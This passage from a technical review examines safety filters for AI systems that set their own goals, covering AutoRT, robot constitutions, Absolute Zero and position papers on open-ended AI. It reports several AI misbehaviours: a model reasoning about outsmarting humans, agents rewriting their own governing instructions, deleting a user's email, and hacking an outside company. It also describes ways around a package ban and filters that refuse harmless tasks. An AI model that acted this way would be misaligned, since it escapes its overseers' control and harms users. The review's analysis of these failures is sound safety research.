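The template produced nonsense such as "open glass" and "close cable". A grammar that allowed "open" only with things that open would avoid much of this. AutoRT's own prompt for RT-2 includes this kind of restriction, with the example that one can open drawers but not an apple. Ahn and colleagues did not test such a grammar, so the gain of 31 percentage points is over about the simplest template one could write.

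The relevance scores are better evidence for free text. Neither the template nor the unguided version received the request, so about 27% is what a method scores by accident. Adding one sentence to the prompt more than doubled the score. A designer could restrict a template to gardening verbs and plants, but would have to do it again for every new request. The guided version's slightly lower feasibility comes from four tasks out of 75 and may be chance.

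AutoRT did not measure the template's safety in this comparison. "Feasible" means only that the robot could do the task, so picking up a knife counts as feasible. We therefore don't know whether free text proposes more dangerous tasks than the template does. A verb list without "cut" or "poke" rules out those actions, but any list with "pick" will eventually produce "pick knife" in a kitchen. Rating the same 225 tasks for safety would have taken little work and answered the question.

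Ahn and colleagues also measured how varied the instructions were by turning each one into a list of numbers, as ELLM does, and calculating the average distance between the lists. Identical instructions score 0, and they treat 1.414 (the square root of 2, the distance between unrelated instructions) as the ideal.

| Source of instructions | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Language Table, written by hand | 0.988 |
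| BC-Z, written by hand | 1.070 |
| RT-1, written by hand | 1.073 |
| AutoRT with the PaLI vision model | 1.100 |
| AutoRT with the FlexCap vision model | 1.137 |

AutoRT's free-text tasks were more varied than RT-1's, but not by much. The version using PaLI scored 0.027 higher on variety than RT-1. Replacing PaLI with FlexCap, while keeping the language model's prompt the same, added a larger gain of 0.037. FlexCap describes objects in more detail, especially their colours, so it yields tasks like "put the plaid shirt in the bag". Some of AutoRT's variety therefore comes from more detailed object descriptions, which a template could use too.

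Retraining RT-1, an earlier robot model, on a mixture of its old data and AutoRT's recordings improved it slightly. It picked things up from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. No one trained a model on data from template tasks for comparison.

### What the filter let through

To test the filter under ordinary conditions, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the language model proposed in 64 scenes. They counted a task as acceptable if it was safe and feasible.

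| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unacceptable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unacceptable tasks, a recall of 55%. With so few unacceptable tasks, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. The filter cut the share of unacceptable tasks from 12% to 6.5%. Some of the 14 that got through may have been infeasible rather than dangerous, since the evaluation counted both as unacceptable.

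The filter wrongly rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which made up 12% of the acceptable tasks and 62% of its rejections. Ahn and colleagues prefer this kind of error, and it does little harm in AutoRT, which needs only one task per scene when the model proposed about four. It would be a bigger problem for a robot that works alongside people. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, calls caution that disrupts the work "overcompliance".

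Human operators turned down the other 14, the only unacceptable tasks in the sample that got past the filter. All 14 arose when AutoRT had chosen a person to control the arm. The prompt for those episodes is the freest and asks for "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions". Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to this demand for variety. If the sample is typical, operators would have had to turn down at least 200 tasks while collecting their 3,060 episodes.

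A person who has to perform a task is a good check on it. In the other 96% of episodes, however, nobody had to read the task first. Ahn and colleagues relied on other safeguards there:

- A robot stopped moving if the force on its joints passed a limit.
- Anyone could stop a robot with a physical emergency button.
- At least one person kept all the robots in sight, unless barriers closed off the area.
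- Staff removed objects that a robot could not safely handle.

Removing dangerous objects strongly limits the goals, because AutoRT proposes tasks only for objects that the robot sees. The staff also gathered more than 100 toys, cans and other items and scattered a different selection around the rooms each day. They chose what to put in the scene and so controlled which objects the goals could mention, much as IMAGINE's partner did. Because of the removal, the 64 test scenes probably contained few dangerous objects, so the 12% rate of unacceptable proposals might be higher in a room that nobody had cleared.

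Reading all 6,650 distinct instructions in advance would take about 18 hours at ten seconds each, which is little work over seven months, but a verdict from one room may not hold in the next. For example, "pick up the cup" is a different task when the cup is full of hot coffee. A reviewer would have to check the picture as well as the words each time.

### Knives, people and toy animals

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, such as sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. They varied the prompt used to propose tasks and tested the filter with and without the rules. One prompt asked for dangerous tasks and gave "pick pen and poke person" as an example.

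| Prompt that proposed the tasks | Unacceptable tasks | Caught without rules in the filter | Caught with rules in the filter | Acceptable tasks refused by the filter with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for dangerous tasks | 36 of 49 | 4 (11%) | 34 (94%) | 0 of 13 |
| Has no rules | 41 of 50 | 12 (29%) | 35 (85%) | 1 of 9 |
| Has the rules | 15 of 50 | 2 (13%) | 10 (67%) | 10 of 35 |

The paper gives the last recall figure as 26 out of 39. This must be an error, because there were only 15 unacceptable tasks. The filter kept 30 tasks, of which 25 were acceptable, so it missed five unacceptable tasks and caught ten. The correct fraction, 10 out of 15, also comes to 67%.

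With written rules, the filter caught at least 67% of the unacceptable tasks, compared with at most 29% without them. Putting the rules in the proposal prompt also cut the number of unacceptable proposals from 41 to 15.

The filter's recall fell from 94% to 67% when the proposing model had read the rules, and its refusals of acceptable tasks rose from none to 29%. A model that has read the rules presumably avoids the obvious violations, which leaves the filter with harder cases. AutoRT normally uses the rules at both steps, so 67% is the relevant number, and it is not far from the 55% in ordinary scenes. A designer who tests a filter on blatantly dangerous goals will overestimate how well it works on the goals the generator writes.

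Ahn and colleagues conclude that the rules work best when applied at both steps. That setup left more usable tasks, with 25 acceptable ones surviving, compared with 13 when the proposing prompt asked for dangerous tasks. It didn't make the surviving tasks safer, since 83% were acceptable, compared with 87% under the dangerous prompt, but with five scenes this difference in percentages doesn't mean much.

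The filter gives the rule behind each rejection, so a reviewer who disagrees can tell which rule to rewrite. In one scene, it rejected cutting paper with scissors because scissors are sharp, and moving a fire extinguisher because it is too heavy. It approved turning the extinguisher to read the label.

### Longer rulebooks

Nine rules cannot cover much, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules instead in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started from ordinary photographs of homes and offices and used an image generator to add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table. A language model then wrote good and bad instructions for each scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. A merging step dropped rules that overlapped or conflicted.

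A model also amended each rule by imagining a case in which the rule gave the wrong answer and rewriting it to fit. Asimov's first law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the new version tells the robot to minimize harm. This is more sensible, but the reviewer now has to trust the model's estimate of harm.

The researchers compared 339 rulebooks, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, by how often the model's verdicts on instructions matched people's. They tested each rulebook in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode, where the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the rulebook. A few of the results:

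| Rulebook | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

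The headline result of 84.3% is an average of normal and adversary modes. In normal mode, the winning rulebook beat having no rules by only four percentage points, and that comparison is biased towards the rulebook because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question. The large gains are in adversary mode, which is an artificial test because its prompt tells the model to keep obeying its rules. An attacker who could rewrite the prompt would be unlikely to include that instruction.

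The winning rulebook would also take a person more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed, compared with less than ten minutes for the 32-rule version, which scored two points lower. Amending rules can also lower scores. Ten rounds of amendment reduced the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

These scores weight missed dangers and needless refusals equally, so they don't show what share of dangers a rulebook catches. In one needless refusal during a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that some people would agree. They argue that no perfect constitution exists, and that people should review and edit any generated one before using it.

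Later models still had trouble with the kind of rule AutoRT uses. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) showed models an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg for each robot arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. Depending on the model, they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of the 164 cases. The leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, recognised the likely injury in written scenarios more than 90% of the time, but none scored above 74% at judging whether an action was safe. Smaller, faster models, which suit a robot's onboard computer, mostly did worse. All of them improved when they had more time to reason, and current models would probably do better still.

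Ordinary code can enforce some rules without a model. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robot crew in which a language model makes the plans and code decides whether the robots may carry them out. The designers generate the planner's instructions from the same specifications that the code enforces, so the two cannot become inconsistent. Code can also enforce a ban on named software packages, like the one in the Absolute Zero system. But to enforce AutoRT's rule about living things, it would need a model to identify what is alive, and that model can make mistakes.

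### Acceptable tasks, harmful behaviour

Even a perfect filter would check only the task. A robot with an acceptable task can still do harm, either because it is clumsy or because it finds a harmful way to succeed. This problem affects fixed grammars as much as free text. XLand's agents, for example, tagged other players to win games whose goals never mentioned tagging.

A robot can cause harm by carrying out a harmless instruction clumsily. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model to write instructions for simulated robots, and counted a result as unsafe if an object fell off the table. Some of the instructions were harmless by design, since the prompt asked for tasks in which objects move gently or not at all. When told to turn a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place, the robot knocked at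 least one object off the table. Karnik and colleagues conclude that filtering instructions is not enough. They give examples but no rate, so their results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The same study suggests that robots can follow a fixed goal language more reliably than free text. In one simulated environment, a robot model trained on template instructions succeeded 79% of the time on those instructions and 3% of the time on varied wordings of the same tasks. In another, where people had written the training instructions, success fell less with rewording, from 90% to 53%. A reviewer who approves a free-text task therefore cannot be confident that a robot trained on templates will understand it as the reviewer did.

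AutoRT's scripted routine failed in 79% of its 73,293 episodes, or about 58,000 attempts at tasks that the filter had approved. Ahn and colleagues do not report how often these failures damaged anything.

Software agents can also pursue an assigned task by harmful means. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents being tested coordinated a multi-day hack of an outside company.

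Many safety tests still focus on the instruction. *Inspect Robots* (2026) includes one that gives six current models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, four unsafe instructions and measures how often they refuse. That test would not detect a robot that breaks a glass while following a safe instruction. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to detecting this kind of harm because it scores safety separately from task success and counts an episode as unsafe if, for instance, the robot presses too hard on something.

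Another approach is to write rules about movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark called SAFE-SMART that translates safety requirements from ordinary language into logical formulas about events over time. A program then checks a recording of the robot against the formulas. This resembles the goal programs that Davidson and colleagues run on recordings of play, except that the program looks for violations instead of awarding points. It works however the generator worded the goal, but someone still has to think of the requirement and translate it correctly. Because the program checks a finished recording, it can detect violations only after they happen.

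To stop harm in progress, a robot needs safeguards that act while it moves. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind's 2025 report on a later family of robot models, describes combining a model's reasoning about safety with low-level systems such as collision avoidance. AutoRT's limit on joint force is also a low-level safeguard. It would stop an arm that was pushing against a table, but it might not stop one that was sliding a light glass towards the edge. The supervisor would have to notice the glass, and might have four other robots to watch.

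## Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own programming tasks

AutoRT's filter had to judge each task from a sentence and a description of the scene. A task written as code seems easier to check, because a computer can run it and record what happens. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such tasks. Each model wrote short Python programs, set itself puzzles about them, and learned from solving the puzzles, with no human-written exercises. Python can express any computation, so it is much less restrictive than the language that Davidson and colleagues used for games.

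### Three puzzles from one program

Every task comes from a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The model has to work out whichever part is missing.

- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the model sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** the model sees several inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits. Python then tests this program on further pairs that the model has not seen.

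The same model proposes and solves the tasks. When it proposes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six of its earlier tasks and an instruction to propose something different. The process started with a single program, which returns its input unchanged.

To set the proposer's reward, the model tries each new task eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

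r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

Trivial and impossible tasks therefore receive no reward. The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts receives 0.875, while one solved seven times receives 0.125. With only eight attempts, a task that the model solves 5% of the time would look impossible about two times in three.

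### One task from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues print an abduction task that shows how the loop works.

1. The proposer writes a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function computes the running totals of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one.
2. The proposer also writes an input. Python runs the function on it and gets the output 1.
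3. The solver sees the function and the output, and reasons in writing without running any code. It first tries the list [1, 2] with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so this fails.
4. After several more failures, it tries [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the function returns the earlier of them, which is 1.
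5. Python runs the function on this answer and confirms it. The solver earns a reward of 1, although the proposer had used a different input.
6. Training updates the model in both roles. If three of the eight trial attempts had succeeded, the proposer would have earned 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

### What is fixed and what is free

The task format is fixed. There are three kinds of puzzle, and each program must be a function that takes at least one input and returns a value. The goal-achievement function is also fixed and nearly always exact, because Python compares the answers. A reviewer could approve both in a few minutes, since predicting a program's output is harmless.

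The model writes the program in free form, along with some of the text around it. Zhao and colleagues put no limits on the message in induction tasks. When they deleted the comments from programs, performance dropped significantly, and they suspect that the comments had carried hints from the proposer to the solver.

In the robot systems, harm comes from pursuing a goal. Absolute Zero can cause harm earlier, while it is still checking a task, because it has to run the task's program in Python to find the output. If the program deletes files, they would be lost during the check.

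A proposed program has to pass three checks:

1. It runs on its input without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of 15 listed Python modules and functions, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs, and `random`.
3. It gives the same output when Python runs it twice.

A proposal that fails earns a penalty of −1, so training also teaches the model to avoid the list.

The third check is an approximation. Zhao and colleagues want programs that always give the same output for a given input, but they test only two runs on one input. A program that returned a different answer once in 1,000 runs would pass 99.8% of the time.

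Even this rough test greatly improves learning. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Python puzzles of the deduction type. When they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four reward combinations they tried. In two of these, the solver earned its reward when its answers agreed with one another, and it learned to repeat the same wrong ones. In the other two, programs with unpredictable outputs filled the training data.

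Reviewers and designers would therefore both want this filter, although it tests whether a task is valid, not whether it is harmful.

### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. All the models below are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with about seven billion parameters.

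| Model | Human-written training tasks | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder version, before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder version, after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Plain version, before training | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Plain version, after Absolute Zero | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CodeR1, the best rival at coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
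| Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival overall | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, the best rival at maths | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The coder version led its rivals by 1.8 points overall and 0.3 points in coding, but the rivals started from different versions of Qwen. When both started from the plain version, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on human-written tasks, finished 1.8 points ahead of Absolute Zero.

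The gain in mathematics is more impressive because the models practised only on code. Their maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on human-written coding tasks gained an average of 0.65.

Learning to choose tasks contributed little to this improvement. When the researchers trained the plain version only as a solver and prompted it for tasks, it reached 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Most of the improvement seems to come from a large supply of tasks with checkable answers.

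### Self-proposed tasks by 2026

Researchers have since extended the method beyond short puzzles. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same loop to agents that answer questions by searching. *SCOPE* (2026) extends it to research and writing, where no program can verify an answer, and reports creative writing scores up to 7.4 points higher than those from training on human-curated data.

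*Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the clearest comparison with human-written tasks. Its proposer explores a simulated environment and writes tasks with checkpoints that a program can verify. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored 59.67 without human-written training tasks and 62.65 with them. Training on self-proposed tasks and then on human-written ones improved the final result.

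*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest goal language so far. One model writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a minimal theoretical computer that can run any program, and a second model learns to predict their output. Both models start from random weights, whereas the Qwen models had already learned from human text. Cowsik and colleagues call the system an initial proof of concept.

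A looser language does not guarantee more varied tasks, however. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new questions look different but exercise the same reasoning skills. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that variety stagnates early in training and that standard measures of wording miss this stagnation. LMA3's count of 9,000 goals had the same weakness as those measures.

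Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to what a model should practise. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a solver's success rate on a task does not show how much the solver would learn from it, so the paper proposes a different reward.

### An alarming chain of thought

At step 132 of training, a Llama model with eight billion parameters was proposing a task. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several such passages from this model but don't say how many.

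The passage may be less sinister than it sounds, because a model could write the same sentence by somewhat exaggerating the job it was given. The proposer is prompted to write an "I.Q. test" that will challenge a "test subject", and its reward is highest when the solver nearly always fails.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that their method still needs oversight, even though it reduces the human work of preparing tasks. They list as a limitation that they did not address how to manage such a system safely. Their three checks would not have caught the passage, because the checks apply only to the program and not to the reasoning that led to it.

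In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of a problem. They tested the released Absolute Zero models on standard safety benchmarks, and every model did worse than it had before training. They also repeated the training for 200 steps, tested the models every ten steps, and found that safety tended to keep falling.

Running the same training on human-written tasks would show whether the decline came from self-proposed tasks or from reinforcement learning on puzzles in general. A filter for harmful tasks would probably not have prevented the decline, since ordinary code puzzles seem to have been enough to cause it.

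### What a package ban forbids

Zhao and colleagues introduced the ban to protect the computer that runs the programs, and the ban would be a poor definition of forbidden tasks. The table is based on the assumption that the filter searches each program for the 15 listed names.

| Program | Package ban | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file with `os.remove` | Allows | Yes |
| Overwrites a file with the built-in function `open` | Allows | Yes |
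| Picks credit card numbers out of a text, with no packages | Allows | Possibly |
| Shuffles a list into a repeatable order with `random` | Refuses | No |
| Finds the weekday of a date with `calendar` | Refuses | No |

The list includes `os.path` and `os.environ` but not `os` itself, so it misses the first program. The prompt tells the proposer to avoid reading files and using the network, but none of the three checks tests for this. Adding `os` to the list would help, but the model could still get around it by using another package with the same function or by building the package's name from two halves while the program ran.

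The ban may also come too late. Zhao and colleagues describe running the program as the first check and searching for banned packages as the second. If their code follows that order, a program can delete a file before the search begins. The repeat runs would then fail because the file was missing, and the system would reject the task only after the file had been deleted.

A program that picks out credit card numbers is a harder problem for the reviewer, because it uses only ordinary text operations, as does a program that picks out phone numbers from a list of contacts. A package ban restricts which tools a program uses, while the reviewer cares about what the program computes.

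### Rice's theorem

A checker that works out what each program computes could not replace the ban without sometimes failing. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always determine whether a program ever returns a negative number. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then returns −1. The new program returns a negative number exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. If the new program deletes a file instead of returning −1, the same argument rules out a perfect detector of file deletion.

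The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `subprocess`. Reading a program can also be enough to determine its behavior. The running-totals function, for example, only adds and compares numbers, so it will never delete a file. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it allows one that is right about many and returns "don't know" for the rest.

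Time limits reduce the theorem's relevance further. A computer can check whether a program does something forbidden on a particular input within ten seconds by running it on that input for ten seconds. Absolute Zero's proposer supplies a particular input, and its prompt asks for programs that finish in that time.

But one run doesn't show how a program will behave on other inputs. In an abduction task, the solver chooses its own input, so a program could run safely on the proposer's input but delete a file when run on the solver's.

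### What a reviewer can still do

The simplest protection is to run all code on an isolated system with no network connection and no important files. This works even if nobody understands the program. Zhao and colleagues recommend that others use a dedicated service for this. The programs that the solver writes in induction tasks need isolation too, because Python also runs them and the researchers describe the package ban only for proposals.

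Isolation limits what a program can affect, but the model still learns from the task. To keep a model from practising how to extract card numbers, someone would have to judge the content of the programs. The full method proposes up to 128 new programs in each of 500 training steps, or up to 64,000 in total. At a minute each, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to read that many, so a model would probably have to review them, with errors like those of AutoRT's filter.

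A reviewer can also use an allowlist, which refuses every program that a simple checker cannot verify. For example, the checker could allow only arithmetic, loops and approved functions such as `len` and `sorted`. It would refuse all packages and the special names that Python code can use to reach hidden parts of the language. It would also reject some harmless programs.

The loss may be small. Among the examples Zhao and colleagues print, the model's programs for summing digits, rebuilding a matrix and finding the longest suitable stretch of a list use no packages. Refusals would not stop training either, because the system fills gaps in a batch with earlier tasks.

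The strictest option is a weaker language. Pu and colleagues built one with 15 operators, two whole-number variables and no loops, so every program finishes and always gives the same output for the same inputs. Programs in this language cannot open files. A reviewer could test a program on all 441 combinations of inputs from −10 to 10.

The weaker language also made training more robust. Without the filter, models whose answers the interpreter graded stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while the equivalent Python models collapsed. With the filter, models trained in the small language reached about 60% on new problems of the same kind. Pu and colleagues did not test whether this training improved the models' coding or mathematics, so the restriction's effect on general ability remains unknown.

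## Two position papers on whether open-ended goal setting is worth its risks

The Absolute Zero models set their own exercises, got better at mathematics, and got worse on safety tests. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each kind of result. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that AI can't surpass people across the board unless it can keep making discoveries indefinitely. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that researchers should deal with the risks of such systems before they are deployed. Both are position papers and report no experiments of their own.

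### Surprising in advance, learnable in hindsight

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider any system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be goals, behaviours or aircraft designs. An observer sees the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

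- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

To check novelty, we stop the observer's learning at some point and let the system keep running. The system must eventually follow every artifact with one that surprises the observer more. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts better.

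A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns the odds and later frames are no harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In one example from Hughes and colleagues, a mouse cannot learn anything from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and a superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them. They treat people as the observers who matter most, especially for safety.

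Other researchers have used the definition. *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates qualifies as open-ended, and Sheth and colleagues use the definition to describe the risks.

### The case for capability

Hughes and colleagues define a superhuman intelligence as one that does a wide range of tasks better than any person can, so it has to find solutions that nobody has shown it. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can't keep doing this, because an observer who had learned everything in the collection would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. The supply of good text may also run out. They conclude that the system has to produce new knowledge as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and testing them.

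Earlier open-ended programs struggled to produce things that were both new and interesting to people. Hughes and colleagues think language models can help because training on human writing has given them a sense of what people find interesting. They suggest four overlapping ways to combine language models with open-ended methods: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation, and evolutionary search. Agents that set their own goals are one version of the reinforcement learning approach.

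Hughes and colleagues find existing systems either open-ended or general, but not both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who then learned from them, but it could only play Go. The XLand agent AdA acquired a wider and wider range of skills until novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its neural network. They expect novelty to level off in POET too, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, once its agents can cross every course its settings allow.

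The argument makes a good case that superhuman AI must discover things, but discovering them "without end" is a much stronger requirement. A system that made a thousand discoveries beyond human ability and then stopped would be superhuman without being open-ended. The argument also gives little support to free-text goals, since Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended even though its only goal was to win.

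### What the capability paper says about safety

In their section on safety, Hughes and colleagues describe solving the problems they raise as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. They warn that such a system could make discoveries with dangerous uses, and that the danger grows when the system acts on them itself. An agent might also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended, or exploit flaws in how they measure success.

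They also argue that safety and open-endedness partly coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, its output is no longer learnable for them, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. A designer who wants an open-ended system therefore has a reason to keep it understandable.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because learnability requires only that the observer's predictions keep improving, and they could improve while remaining poor. The observer also learns from artifacts that already exist, whereas a reviewer has to judge a goal before the agent pursues it. And a person could learn to predict a harmful system very well without being able to stop it.

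Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guiding open-ended systems is a separate problem. These systems often have no clear objective that a designer could adjust, and they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". The paper describes steering such a system without ending its open-endedness as an open problem. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem".

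### The case for safety first

Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before deployment, and in one passage before "further development". They start from the same definition and treat novelty as a warning. A safety engineer normally tries to list the ways a system could fail and tests for each one, but a system that keeps producing things its designers never planned for can fail in ways that aren't on the list. Passing a test today is also little evidence that next year's artifacts will be safe.

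They express this as a formula in which one artifact's estimated harm is below some threshold and a later artifact's is above it. The formula describes a failure but doesn't show that one will happen. They make a similar point about the version for human values, which they say does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

Unpredictability is dangerous when the possible artifacts include harmful ones that nobody has checked. Suppose a reviewer has approved all 256 of IMAGINE's goals. Nobody can predict which goal the agent will choose next, but it will be an approved one. Unchecked harmful artifacts are a much bigger problem for free text than for a small grammar. A grammar doesn't remove the problem, though, as the tagging by XLand's agents showed.

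The second complaint, from *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), is that open-ended AI trades control for creativity. The paper distinguishes what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents want. Evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction, but people want sex and use birth control. Most engineers try to reward exactly what they want, but in open-ended search the designer rewards something indirect, such as novelty, and hopes that useful things will emerge.

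Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a defect, since they point out that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, came from pursuing more than reproduction. They offer few confident recommendations, because the evidence on whether people can control open-ended search is mixed. People bred tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads they released in Australia to control a pest wreaked havoc and left the pest unharmed.

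Sheth and colleagues add that guidance suited to an agent early in training may not work after the agent has learned new skills or changed its surroundings. Their examples come from reports about OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's accounts and files. One agent began deleting a user's email after the software compressed its full memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

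The second case is better evidence because the agent changed the rules that were supposed to guide it. The first agent forgot a constraint while pursuing an assigned task, which could also happen to an agent that never sets its own goals.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues' boldest claim is that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

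They assert this conflict without proving or measuring it. Their only example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The example has no slower-growing or less varied registry for comparison, and user counts don't measure novelty. Fast-growing software often has security holes, whether or not it is open-ended.

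AutoRT suggests that the claim is too strong as stated. Adding the written rules to the task-proposal prompt improved both safety and the output of usable tasks. Ahn and colleagues didn't measure novelty in that test, so it may have fallen, but the argument doesn't show that it had to.

It is easy to defend the more limited claim that open-endedness conflicts with reviewability when the review budget is fixed. Suppose a person checks each new goal in ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If an agent proposes 1,000 goals an hour and 90% of them are new, 540 new goals go unread every hour. The designer could close the gap by slowing the agent to 400 goals an hour, cutting the share of new goals to 36%, or hiring two more reviewers. With a fixed list of goals, the reviewer can reuse old verdicts, so a faster agent eventually adds no review work.

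### Limits on what the agent may aim at

Sheth and colleagues suggest several safeguards that could apply to the choice of goals, but present them as research directions and do not test them.

One approach is to keep exploration within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe, but this distance is hard to measure. For the kitchen robot, a safe goal and a dangerous one can contain the same words in a different order. A designer would have to measure distance by what happens, which is much harder for free text than for goals that a program can run on recordings. The designer would also have to decide whether each newly approved behaviour extends the safe region. Extending it could let a long series of small steps lead somewhere dangerous, while keeping it fixed may mean the agent runs out of new things to do.

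A second safeguard is a complexity budget, which limits how much artifacts can change from one to the next. A goal grammar makes this limit easy to set. Allowing the kitchen robot two steps instead of three shortens its list of goals by 96%. The length of a free-text goal doesn't reliably indicate its complexity, since "make dinner" is two words long and could involve dozens of steps.

Sheth and colleagues also recommend written principles for things an agent must never do, with language models reasoning about whether a proposal complies, but they accept that principles cannot cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. AutoRT already works this way, and its filter caught only 55% of unacceptable tasks in ordinary scenes.

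Their most practical proposal is layered review, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every artifact and passes the worrying ones to a more capable model or a person. This saves a lot of reading, but anything the monitor misses never reaches the later layers. If the monitor flags 90% of the unacceptable goals and the person rejects 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%. A designer should therefore set the monitor to flag far too much, even though this gives the person more to review.

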